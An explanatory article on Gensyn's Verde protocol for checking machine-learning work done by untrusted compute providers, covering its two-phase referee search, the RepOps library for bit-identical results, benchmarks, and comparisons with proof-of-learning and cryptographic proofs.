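# Verde: Gensyn's protocol for verifying machine-learning work done by untrusted computers

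## What problem does Verde solve that earlier checks did not?

Verde is a protocol for checking machine-learning work that runs on computers the client does not control. Gensyn, a company building an open market in computing power, published it in February 2025. It covers training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) and inference (running a finished model to get an answer). Two or more providers do the same job, and the client accepts the result if they all agree. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. Verde depends on a companion library, RepOps, which makes different hardware produce exactly the same results, bit for bit.

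Suppose a client wants to train a language model but has no suitable hardware. The client sends the starting weights, the data and the training settings to a stranger who has graphics processors (GPUs), and some days later receives a file of a few billion numbers. Nothing in the file records how the stranger produced them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of provider who could exploit this. A lazy provider stops training early and returns an approximate result. The model works somewhat worse than it should, but the client has no properly trained copy to compare it with. A malicious provider may do all the work but tamper with the data, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it. Ordinary test scores would hardly reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

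In *Verde*, its announcement of the protocol, Gensyn rejects relying on trusted parties for its own market because a list of approved suppliers would shut out most small ones, and having a trusted intermediary repeat every job would cost too much. Trusted hardware, meaning chips with a sealed area that certifies the code running inside it, requires the client to trust the manufacturer instead. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that researchers found several vulnerabilities in early versions and that most GPUs lack the feature.

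### The parts of a training run

Every other check examines how the weights were produced. Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), the software calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and a rule called the optimizer adjusts the weights accordingly. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps running averages for every weight, and this optimizer state takes up twice as much space as the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state after a given step. Anyone with a checkpoint, the data and the settings can resume training from that step.

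The work within a step forms a computational graph, a network of operators such as matrix multiplications and additions. Each operator takes arrays of numbers from earlier operators and passes its result to later ones. If all parties sort the graph in the same way, placing each operator after those it depends on, they share the same numbered list of the step's operators.

Checkpoints are far too big to send often, so checking schemes use hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Sending the hash of a checkpoint is therefore a commitment: the provider can reveal the checkpoint later and anyone can confirm that it matches, but the provider can't practically substitute a different one. A Merkle tree extends this to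 many items by hashing each item, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single root remains. The root commits the provider to every item, and the provider can show that one item is among 1,024 by supplying only ten more hashes.

### Checks that sample the training log

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which asks the provider to save checkpoints during training and hand over the log. According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier re-executes only the segments between checkpoints in which the weights changed most, then checks whether the results agree with the log. This assumes that honest training tends to change the weights in small updates. A provider who skipped part of the training and pasted in weights from elsewhere would leave a large jump, which the verifier would check first.

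The provider also knows how the verifier chooses which segments to check, so it can keep a fabrication out of those segments by spreading it over many small changes. Honest machines rarely arrive at exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept a near match, which gives a forger more room. In the 2023 paper *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang and colleagues exploited such weaknesses in practical spoofing attacks, in which the provider produces a log that passes verification without having done the training it records.

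Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. A model tends to slightly overfit the examples it has just seen, so the verifier queries each checkpoint to test whether it has memorised the batches that supposedly came just before it. A provider who skipped those batches would have trouble showing this effect. Gensyn presents the method as an improvement on proof-of-learning, but says both miss small manipulations of the data, including backdoored examples. A handful of poisoned examples among millions barely changes the weights, and the model will still have memorised the legitimate batches. Both methods are therefore more likely to catch a provider who skips work than one who subtly tampers with the data.

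A later version of proof-of-learning might well defeat the known forgeries, but replaying selected checkpoints would still give evidence about only a sample of the training. In their November 2026 survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang still class proof-of-learning among the methods that need little computation and give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

### Cryptographic proofs

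A cryptographic proof avoids relying on sampling or on assumptions about how training usually looks. The provider returns the result with a proof that anyone can check quickly and a cheat cannot feasibly forge. To produce the proof, the provider rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail.

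Xia and colleagues explain why proving is so slow. AI chips are good at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every activation and, in training, every gradient. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

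When Verde came out, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a job took at least ten thousand times as much work as running it. For a network of 125 million parameters, they reported that proving a single forward pass took over a minute. They gave about 15 minutes for proving a training step of the same network, but that figure comes from a 2024 system called Kaizen, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. Because the two timings describe different models, their ratio doesn't measure how much harder training is to prove than inference.

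For inference, those numbers are now far out of date. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model's weights once and then prove that a given reply came from them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and against attackers who alter replies in transit. It was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token (a word or fragment of a word). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in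 about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as normal serving across runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one earlier system had proved inference on this model, and that it needed 14.3 hours per thousand tokens. At FlashProve's rate, a thousand tokens take about nine seconds.

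What one of these proofs covers is narrower than the headline suggests. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the description of a rival system, sets out the limits:

- FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default a proof checks a single token, the most probable continuation of the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, by a looser standard.
- It does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that chat services commonly use, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply.
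- The proof concerns a whole-number version of the model, whose top choice differs from that of the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

Sable's proofs cover entire replies, including sampling, and take 41 to 50 times as much computation as running its own whole-number model. However, the proofs are much larger and do not hide the weights. The models in its tests had about 30 billion parameters. Both systems have cut the overhead of proving inference from a factor of about 10,000 to about 100.

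Training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and the prover must also cover a backward pass and an optimizer update at every step. The best figures are for low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which leaves the base model fixed and trains only a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues cite two to four minutes of proving per step on one data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per step, a modest job of 1,000 steps would take about four minutes to run and almost three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is hard to know how much of the gain is real.

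Nobody has come close to this for full training of a large language model. Liang and colleagues call a direct proof of every backward pass impractical with current techniques. Instead, they have the provider commit to a finished checkpoint and then prove its score on test sequences that an auditor picks after the commitment. The time this takes does not depend on how long training lasted, and it was 131 seconds for the operations they covered in a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a test could expose the lazy provider if the score came out too low, but it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to pick an input that triggers it.

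In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang made a more ambitious proposal in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They quote an earlier estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, and argue that a different design could avoid this. The trainer would publish Merkle roots of intermediate values during the run and afterwards prove only the parts that an auditor challenges at random. They expect the trainer's overhead to stay below ten per cent, excluding the expense of proving, and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. Since Verde appeared, the case for a cheaper method than proof has therefore weakened for inference but changed little for training.

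### Refereed delegation

The cheaper method starts with hiring more than one provider. The client could give five providers the same job and accept the majority answer, which works as long as at least three are honest. Refereed delegation gives the right result if even one of the five is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) cites work on this idea in theoretical computer science going back to 1988. Verde takes its form from *Refereed delegation of computation*, a 2013 paper by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum.

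They observed, as Arun and colleagues retell it, that if two runs of a program begin in the same state and end in different ones, some step must have started from the same state in both runs but produced different states. At least one of the providers performed that step wrongly, so the referee only has to find it.

Binary search finds the disputed step quickly. The referee asks both providers for a hash of their state halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half; if they differ, the runs diverged in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it reaches a single step whose starting state both providers accept and whose outcome they dispute. For a run of a million steps, this takes about twenty questions. The referee then carries out that step itself and checks whose hash is right. Because the hashes are commitments, neither provider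 can substitute a different state later in the search.

Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation, since at least two providers each do the whole job, but this is far less than the thousandfold increase from proving a fine-tuning step. Its guarantee also depends on at least one provider being honest, whereas a proof can be checked without trusting whoever produced it. If all the providers return the same false result, no dispute arises.

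The scheme's first large use was on blockchains. All of a blockchain's validators repeat every computation recorded on it, which makes long programs very expensive to run there. TrueBit and Arbitrum, two systems from the late 2010s, run the work elsewhere and post only the result to the chain. The chain treats that result as correct unless someone challenges it, in which case the chain acts as referee. Gensyn points out that such a system can settle a dispute over a whole block of transactions by re-running one program step.

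Agatha, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2021, brought the approach to neural networks. It sorts the computational graph of an inference into an ordered list, so that the referee can search for the first disputed operator as it would for a disputed instruction. According to Gensyn, Agatha uses fixed-point numbers so that honest machines get the same results. These numbers have a set number of digits after the point and add up the same way on every chip, but they severely restrict the range of values that a program can represent, so Gensyn argues that the method does not carry over to training. A later check on inference, TOPLOC, uses ordinary arithmetic and compares approximate fingerprints that tolerate small discrepancies. This also fails in training, because each step builds on the last and the discrepancies grow.

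One of two obstacles for Verde's designers was the size of a model's state. The original scheme suits processor programs, in which each step is small. The state of a model with 8 billion parameters, including Adam's running averages, takes up about 96 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash it on an Apple M3 machine. Hashing it after every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 17 days. Even after the disputed training step was found, a referee would need more memory than the checkpoint occupies to repeat it. Verde therefore continues the search inside the step, down to a single operator.

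The other obstacle was that honest providers can get different results from the same program. Processors round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. Even two Nvidia models, the A100 and the H100, can produce different results. Results that differ only in the last digit have completely different hashes, so two honest providers would end up in a dispute. The referee, repeating the operation on a third machine, could then rule against either of them.

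## How does the referee find the operation on which two providers disagree?

Verde searches in two phases, first for the training step at which the two runs diverged and then for the operator within that step. The providers do most of the computation by re-running short stretches of the job. The referee mainly compares hashes, and at the end it runs at most one operation.

### Setting up the job

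The client specifies the model, its starting weights, the training data and settings such as the optimizer and batch size. These instructions must also determine the order of the examples and any random numbers, so that honest providers have no choices to make. The client can fix the random numbers by specifying a seed, because software generates the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The model is given as a computational graph in a standard format such as ONNX, with its operators in an agreed order.

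The referee can access the graph, the starting weights and the data, but lacks the computing power to train the model. In its announcement of the protocol, Gensyn suggests using a jury of verifiers or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) as the referee. A client can also referee its own job.

Each provider runs the whole job, saves checkpoints and sends the referee a hash of the last one. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result and the referee does not search for a disagreement.

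### Phase 1: finding the training step

Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Provider A is honest, but provider B tampered with step 5,238, which changed everything after it. The referee knows only that the final hashes differ.

1. Both providers send their 20 hashes. These agree up to step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600, so the runs diverged somewhere in those 400 steps.
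2. Both providers load their checkpoint from step 5,200 and repeat the 400 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. The new hashes agree at step 5,220 and differ at step 5,240.
3. Both repeat those 20 steps and hash the result of every one. The hashes agree after step 5,237 and differ after step 5,238.

The referee now has one starting hash that both providers accept and two different hashes for the end of the step. B can't change its account between rounds, because each new list must start with the hash both providers accepted and end with the one B already gave for the end of that segment.

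Each provider has re-run 400 steps and then 20, and will repeat the disputed step once more in Phase 2, for a total of 421 steps, or 5.3% of the job. With N checkpoints at each level, a provider repeats 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ... of the job, which is always less than 1/(N − 1). Arun and colleagues accordingly put this share at under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100.

Saving more checkpoints reduces the computation that has to be repeated but takes more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters in FP32 (32-bit floating point, or four bytes per number), the weights take up 32 gigabytes and Adam's optimizer state takes up another 64.

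| Checkpoints per level | Share of job repeated | Storage, weights only | Storage with Adam's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.92 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes, but they count only the weights. A provider using Adam can't resume training properly from the weights alone, so the last column is the realistic one. A data centre can easily spare two terabytes, but a laptop owner, whom Gensyn also hopes to attract, probably can't. Low-rank fine-tuning needs far less storage, because training changes only a small add-on and the provider can store the base model once.

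Verde has providers send all their hashes for a level at once, instead of using the original scheme's binary search. With fewer than 100 short hashes, this takes less time than repeated questions and answers. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar protocol for checking inference, which searches the computational graph but tolerates small numerical differences. On BERT-large, an older language model, splitting the graph into 12 parts each time took about three rounds, compared with about 11 when splitting it in two, which supports Verde's choice.

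In Gensyn's later account of Verde, providers instead commit to every training step, and a second Merkle tree combines these commitments under a single root that covers the entire run. Hashing after every step would bring back the computation that widely spaced checkpoints avoid, and Gensyn gives no timings for it.

The same search works for inference. A language model produces each token with one forward pass, so Phase 1 finds the first pass on which the providers disagree.

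### Phase 2: finding the operator

The referee may not have enough memory to repeat all of step 5,238, so both providers repeat it and record it operator by operator.

The graph they use for this covers the whole step. Software can derive the backward pass automatically from the forward pass, and the optimizer's updates are operators as well. Extra nodes bring in the weights and the training data. For each node, a provider records:

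- the nodes that supply its inputs and the nodes that receive its outputs
- the operator and its settings
- a hash of every tensor (an array of numbers) that enters it
- a hash of every tensor that leaves it.

Each provider hashes its record of each node and sends the referee the hashes in the agreed order. At 32 bytes per hash, even a graph of 20,000 nodes produces a list of only 640 kilobytes. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and asks both providers for that node's full record.

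This works only if the list of nodes B sends in Phase 2 is tied to the checkpoint hash it committed to in Phase 1. If the hash covered only the weights and optimizer state, B could give a false hash in Phase 1, then perform the step correctly in Phase 2 and send a list identical to A's. The referee would find no disputed operator and couldn't tell which provider had lied.

Verde prevents this by using the same node hashes in both phases. The commitment to a checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the node hashes of the training step that produced the checkpoint. These include hashes of the updated weights and optimizer state, so the root commits a provider to the new state and every operation in the step that produced it. In Phase 2, the referee rebuilds the root from each provider's list and compares it with that provider's hash from Phase 1. If B sends A's list, the rebuilt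 root won't match B's earlier hash, and the referee will know that B has changed its account. B can pass this check only by sending the list it committed to in Phase 1, which contains at least one false record.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, each of these commitments takes longer than the 15 seconds that Arun and colleagues measured, because their measurement covered only the weights and optimizer state, and the node records also require hashes of the activations and gradients. Still, 20 commitments at 15 seconds each take five minutes, so even several times that would be a small part of a run lasting days.

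### Reaching a verdict

What the referee does with the two records depends on how they differ.

If B left out a layer or changed an operator's settings, the two records describe different graphs. The referee then compares both with the graph the client supplied.

If the records differ in the hash of an input tensor, the referee checks the tensor's source. Suppose B pasted in weights from another model at the start of the step. The weights should have come from the checkpoint after step 5,237, which both providers accepted, so the referee asks each for a Merkle proof that its tensor belongs to that checkpoint. Only A can produce one. If the tensor should have come from an earlier operator in the same step, the referee asks for that operator's record. Both providers agree on that record because it comes before the first disputed one, so the referee can use its output hash to tell which provider's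 input hash is right.

The referee has to run the operator itself only when both providers agree on the operator and its inputs but give different outputs. It then obtains the input tensors from a provider, checks them against the hashes that both accepted, runs the operator and hashes the result.

Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They say the largest operator in most transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) is the multiplication that scores each token's relevance to the others. It splits into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes each. Some operators save the referee less. For example, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B multiplies by a 128,256 by 4,096 matrix, which takes up 2.1 gigabytes in FP32. If a referee couldn't hold this matrix, the protocol would allow it to have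 the providers divide the operator into smaller ones and continue the search.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

A client can hire any number of providers. If at least one is honest, the referee will accept the honest result and obtain proof against every provider who returned a different one. The referee treats providers with the same result as a single party and settles disputes between two parties at a time, either one after another or as a knockout tournament.

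Dishonest providers can't outvote an honest one, however many there are, but they can waste its time. If an honest provider had to dispute ten false results one after another, it might have to repeat 5.3% of the job ten times. In a tournament with 16 different results, it would face only four opponents.

If all the providers are dishonest and their results differ, the referee can still prove all but one of them wrong. It then accepts the remaining result, which is also wrong, and has no proof against the provider who returned it.

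The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- At least one provider does the job correctly, keeps its checkpoints and answers the referee's requests.
- The referee knows which program and data the client specified. Without them, it couldn't tell a correct graph from an altered one.
- Every random choice follows from the client's instructions.
- The same operation gives identical bits on every honest machine, including the referee's. RepOps exists to ensure this.
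- Nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.

Other designs replace one of these assumptions with another. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check training without requiring identical bits. A committee repeats parts of the run and accepts small differences in the gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to adjust each weight. Providers can therefore use ordinary GPU software, but whoever calibrates the permitted differences must be honest, as must most of the committee. The paper also excludes attacks on the optimizer state, which Verde covers because its graph includes the optimizer's updates.

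### Collusion between providers

Verde requires only one honest provider, but a client who hires two has to hope that they are independent. If one person secretly runs both, that person can do a shortened version of the job once and submit the result twice. The match raises no suspicion, because honest providers should also return identical results.

If colluders control a tenth of a large pool and the client picks two providers at random, the chance that both are colluders is about 1 in 100. With three providers, the chance that all three are colluders falls to about 1 in 1,000, but the client pays for a third full run. The risk could be higher if accounts are cheap to open, since one person with a few machines could pose as many providers.

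Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Verde needs a broad supply of providers who are unlikely to collude. They also warn that providers' faults may be related, for example when two of them rent machines in the same data centre. Random hardware errors would probably differ between the runs and lead to a dispute. But an intruder who altered a shared copy of the training data could corrupt both runs in the same way, and so could a bug in RepOps, which every provider must use.

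The paper leaves payments and penalties to later work and points to a blockchain protocol called BoLD as a possible template. In *BoLD*, each party backs its claim about a program's outcome with a deposit (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024). A similar deposit would discourage a provider from cheating alone, but it would be less effective against a group. Colluders can compare the jobs they receive and cheat only when the client has hired two of them for the same job. The client could make this riskier by sometimes hiring a third provider without telling the others.

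### The cost of a dispute

Arun and colleagues implemented the dispute procedure, but their benchmarks measure only RepOps. They don't report how long a dispute takes, how much data the parties exchange or how much work the referee does. The 5.3% figure for repeated training was calculated, and the hundredfold saving for the referee was estimated. On a four-day training run, repeating 5.3% would take each provider about five hours, plus the time to hash tensors, load checkpoints and wait for replies.

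The closest measurements come from Yao and colleagues, who ran disputes over inference on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the graph in two. The party challenging the result did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. Recording the moves on an Ethereum test network used about 2 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. These figures exclude network delays. A dispute over training would probably take much longer, because the referee would also have to search for the disputed step.

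### A smart contract as referee

A provider may not want the client as referee, since a client could save money by ruling against every provider. A public blockchain has no stake in the outcome. The documentation for BoLD, the version of the protocol that Arbitrum uses, describes Ethereum as the referee and gives Ethereum's neutrality as one reason for choosing it.

A smart contract can easily compare hashes and check Merkle proofs, so Ethereum could handle most of a Verde dispute. Running the disputed operator would be harder. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that blockchain disputes rely on dividing a computation into pieces small enough for the chain to repeat. A single processor instruction is small enough, but a large matrix multiplication isn't. Ethereum also has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so a contract would have to imitate it with whole numbers.

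Multiplying one vector by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes almost 17 million multiplications and about as many additions. Even if each operation used only one unit of gas, the arithmetic would use more than 16 times as much gas as an entire dispute did in the tests by Yao and colleagues. Emulating floating-point arithmetic would use even more.

Arun and colleagues leave the smart contract to future work, but their idea of dividing an operator into smaller steps suggests a solution. RepOps adds the terms of a matrix multiplication in a fixed order, so honest machines get the same partial sums. If providers also committed to these sums and to the individual numbers in each tensor, the search could continue down to one multiplication and one addition, which would be simple enough for a contract to reproduce.

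Yao and colleagues instead settle the last operator outside the contract. Either the provider submits a proof that its output lies within the permitted error, or a small committee re-runs the operator and votes. A vote avoids expensive arithmetic on the blockchain, but it gives the right answer only if most of the committee is honest. A client who settled Verde disputes by vote would depend on an honest majority, which refereed delegation was meant to avoid.

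## How does RepOps make different machines return the same bits, and at what cost?

RepOps makes every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. The order matters because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. FP32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

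- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

The 1 disappears when the processor adds it to −100,000,000, because the exact answer, −99,999,999, rounds back to −100,000,000. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the sum.

### Why honest machines differ

To compute each number in the result of a matrix multiplication, a program multiplies a row of one matrix by a column of the other, entry by entry, and adds the products. With 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, each sum has 4,096 terms. To keep a GPU's thousands of cores busy, software often splits a long sum into pieces, computes them on different cores and adds the partial sums at the end. How it splits the sum depends on the GPU, the software version and the shape of the matrices. *Bit-Exact AI Inference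 Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that even the number of requests a server handles together can change the numbers computed for each reply.

The chip's design also affects the result. Nvidia's GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication in Tensor Cores, special circuits that add several products at once in a way software can't change. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Hawkeye* how these circuits add 16-bit numbers. The A100's generation adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the H100's adds all sixteen together and keeps one more binary digit along the way.

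Most of these differences are systematic rather than random. Cankaya ran unmodified inference software repeatedly and got identical bits when the GPU model, software, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The exceptions came from a few kernels (small programs that carry out operators on a GPU) in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, has a deterministic mode that makes repeated runs on one GPU match. It doesn't make results match across different GPU models, which Verde needs so that providers can choose their own hardware.

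### Fixing the order

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, prescribes the exact result of each individual addition and multiplication. Two processors that follow it will get the same bits if they do the same operations in the same order. Arun and colleagues enforce this in matrix multiplication by restricting only the innermost of three loops:

```
for each row i of A:             # any order, or in parallel
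    for each column j of B:      # any order, or in parallel
        total = 0
        for k = 1 to K:          # always in this order
            total = total + A[i][k] × B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = total
```

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million totals. None depends on another, so the GPU can compute them in parallel. RepOps only rules out splitting a single total between cores. This slows the work fairly little for large matrices, because there are enough totals to keep every core busy. A 256-by-256 result has only 65,536 totals, and at that size RepOps took about three times as long as the standard software.

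GPUs process matrices in tiles, blocks small enough to fit in fast memory. According to Gensyn's *Internals*, a technical guide to the library, RepOps adjusts the size of the output tile to each GPU's memory but keeps the tile size along the dimension being summed the same on every GPU. A GPU with more memory can therefore compute more totals at once without changing the order of additions within any of them. RepOps keeps the running totals in FP32.

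A fixed order is not enough by itself. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, their account of a language model that Gensyn trained with RepOps, describe several other differences between machines, and Gensyn's guide adds to the list:

- A processor can calculate a × b + c as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as a multiplication and an addition, which round separately. Compilers choose between them unpredictably, so RepOps imposes one choice.
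- IEEE 754 doesn't fix the results of functions such as exp and sin in the same way, and Nvidia's built-in approximations can be off by two units in the last digit. RepOps uses correctly rounded versions, which always return the representable number closest to the true value. For the error function, which some models use between layers, it works with extra digits in fixed-point arithmetic.
- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers, known as subnormals, with zero. Ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs normally keep them. RepOps makes every machine replace them.
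- The same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator. A client's seed therefore settles the random choices only if all providers use the same generator. RepOps calculates the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the number of cores makes no difference.

Gensyn's descriptions of the multiply-add are inconsistent. Its guide specifies the fused operation, whereas Donaghy and colleagues say RepOps keeps the multiplication and addition separate. Either choice gives reproducible results if every provider uses it, but providers that chose differently wouldn't get matching results.

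Software updates can cause the same problem. Gensyn warns that version 0.6.0 of REE, its packaged runtime for inference, changed the exact output of a normalisation kernel. A client using Verde therefore has to specify the version of RepOps along with the model and data.

### The 2025 benchmarks

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch running on cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast operators. They used FP32 throughout and tested four Nvidia GPUs: a T4, an RTX 3090 and two versions of the A100, with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory. In the training tests, they tried batches of two to eight examples and reported the slowest case.

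DistilBERT, the smallest model tested, has 66 million parameters, and the two Llama models have about 1 billion and 8 billion. The 80-gigabyte GPU didn't have enough memory to train the larger Llama fully in FP32, so the tests measured low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) instead. The last column below doubles the cost to cover two providers.

| Job | GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Cost with two providers, compared with one ordinary run |
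|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, training | T4 | 258% | 7.2× |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2× |
| Llama 1B, training | T4 | 374% | 9.5× |
| Llama 1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3× |
| Llama 1B, inference | T4 | 218% | 6.4× |
| Llama 1B, inference | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 3.2× |
| Llama 8B, inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 4.0× |
| Llama 8B, LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5× |

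RepOps did best with a large model and plenty of memory. Arun and colleagues say the results for DistilBERT were poor because the model is small, which leaves less work to do in parallel, and because they hadn't optimized several operators. They attribute the T4's trouble with Llama to memory transfers.

The Verde paper's overhead figures are less consistent for matrix multiplication on its own. For large matrices, the introduction gives under 30%, the description of the method gives 30% to 60%, and the results section gives about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on the RTX 3090. The figures in the results section are probably the most reliable, since they name the hardware.

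Arun and colleagues say that refereed delegation with RepOps takes less than ten times as much compute as an ordinary run. Their measurements support this, though only just for Llama 1B on the T4, and the figures don't include the overhead of saving checkpoints and settling disputes.

The comparison also assumes that the ordinary run uses FP32, but most people now train language models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but only eight binary digits of precision. It takes half the memory and lets the GPU use its Tensor Cores, which Badash and colleagues describe as at least ten times as fast as the GPU's general-purpose cores for some calculations. A client who switches from bf16 to RepOps in FP32 loses that speed on top of the 67%.

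### Lower precision and more GPUs

In 2025, RepOps supported only FP32 and jobs that fitted on a single GPU. By September 2026, Gensyn had used it to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 H100s in six servers. Donaghy and colleagues also compared its speed with an optimized PyTorch version in bf16. These figures show how many tokens each version processed per second, without the time for hashing:

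| GPUs | PyTorch, bf16 | RepOps, bf16 | RepOps, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 23,600 (12.2× slower) | 42,100 (6.8× slower) |
| 48 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 (8.8× slower) | 217,500 (5.2× slower) |

The gap is much wider than the 67% measured in 2025. With two providers, a job on eight GPUs would cost about 24 times as much as an ordinary bf16 run, or nearly 14 times as much with int8. This is still far cheaper than a cryptographic proof, but a client can no longer expect to pay less than ten times the ordinary price.

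The gap is smaller on 48 GPUs partly because the servers had a slow network. This slowed PyTorch more than RepOps, because PyTorch spent less of its time calculating. On a faster network, the gap would probably be closer to the one on eight GPUs. Gensyn also hashed the model's state after every step, and each hash took about six seconds. With hashing included, the int8 version on 48 GPUs was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. A Verde provider who hashes only occasional checkpoints would avoid most of this hashing time.

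Gensyn trained OPEN-1B in int8, which represents most of the numbers in the large matrix multiplications as 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the total is the same in any order, and RepOps can use Tensor Cores and still return the same bits on different machines. It probably can't in bf16, because different generations of Tensor Cores add floating-point numbers differently.

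The extra speed came with somewhat lower quality. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token, was about 2.6. This was about 0.2 higher than the loss of a bf16 version trained on the same data in PyTorch.

Using several GPUs creates another sum whose order matters. Each GPU calculates gradients from its own share of the examples, and the cluster has to add them together. Nvidia's communication library chooses an order that depends on the cluster's layout. Donaghy and colleagues replaced it with a fixed procedure:

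1. Within a server, each GPU takes responsibility for part of the model, collects the other GPUs' gradients for that part and adds them in numerical order.
2. Pairs of servers add their totals, then pairs of pairs, until all the servers have the same result.

A single machine can later repeat the work of all 48 GPUs, one GPU at a time, and add the gradients in the same order. Combining totals between two servers took 1.13 times as long as with Nvidia's library. With six servers it took 3.54 times as long, because six servers form three pairs, which can't themselves be paired evenly.

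The examples also have to arrive in the same order, so Gensyn's software arranges the whole training set into one sequence before dividing it among the GPUs. Adding GPUs then changes only which GPU reads each example.

OPEN-1B largely removes the one-GPU limit, but the model was small enough for each GPU to process complete examples. Developers of larger models often also divide individual matrix multiplications between GPUs. This can split the inner sum that RepOps keeps in order, and the OPEN-1B run didn't test that case.

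### Hardware and model coverage in late 2026

RepOps now runs on x86 and ARM CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. For inference, REE can split a model's layers across several GPUs, so it can run models with up to 72 billion parameters. The split doesn't change the output.

Recent versions of REE also cover more kinds of model. Version 0.6.0 added int8 attention and matrix multiplication for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Version 0.7.0 added more attention and mixture-of-experts kernels. It also added an experimental way to run compressed models, but only on the H100. Version 0.8.0 uses bf16 by default on Apple's chips and speeds up inference on Nvidia's, according to Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*.

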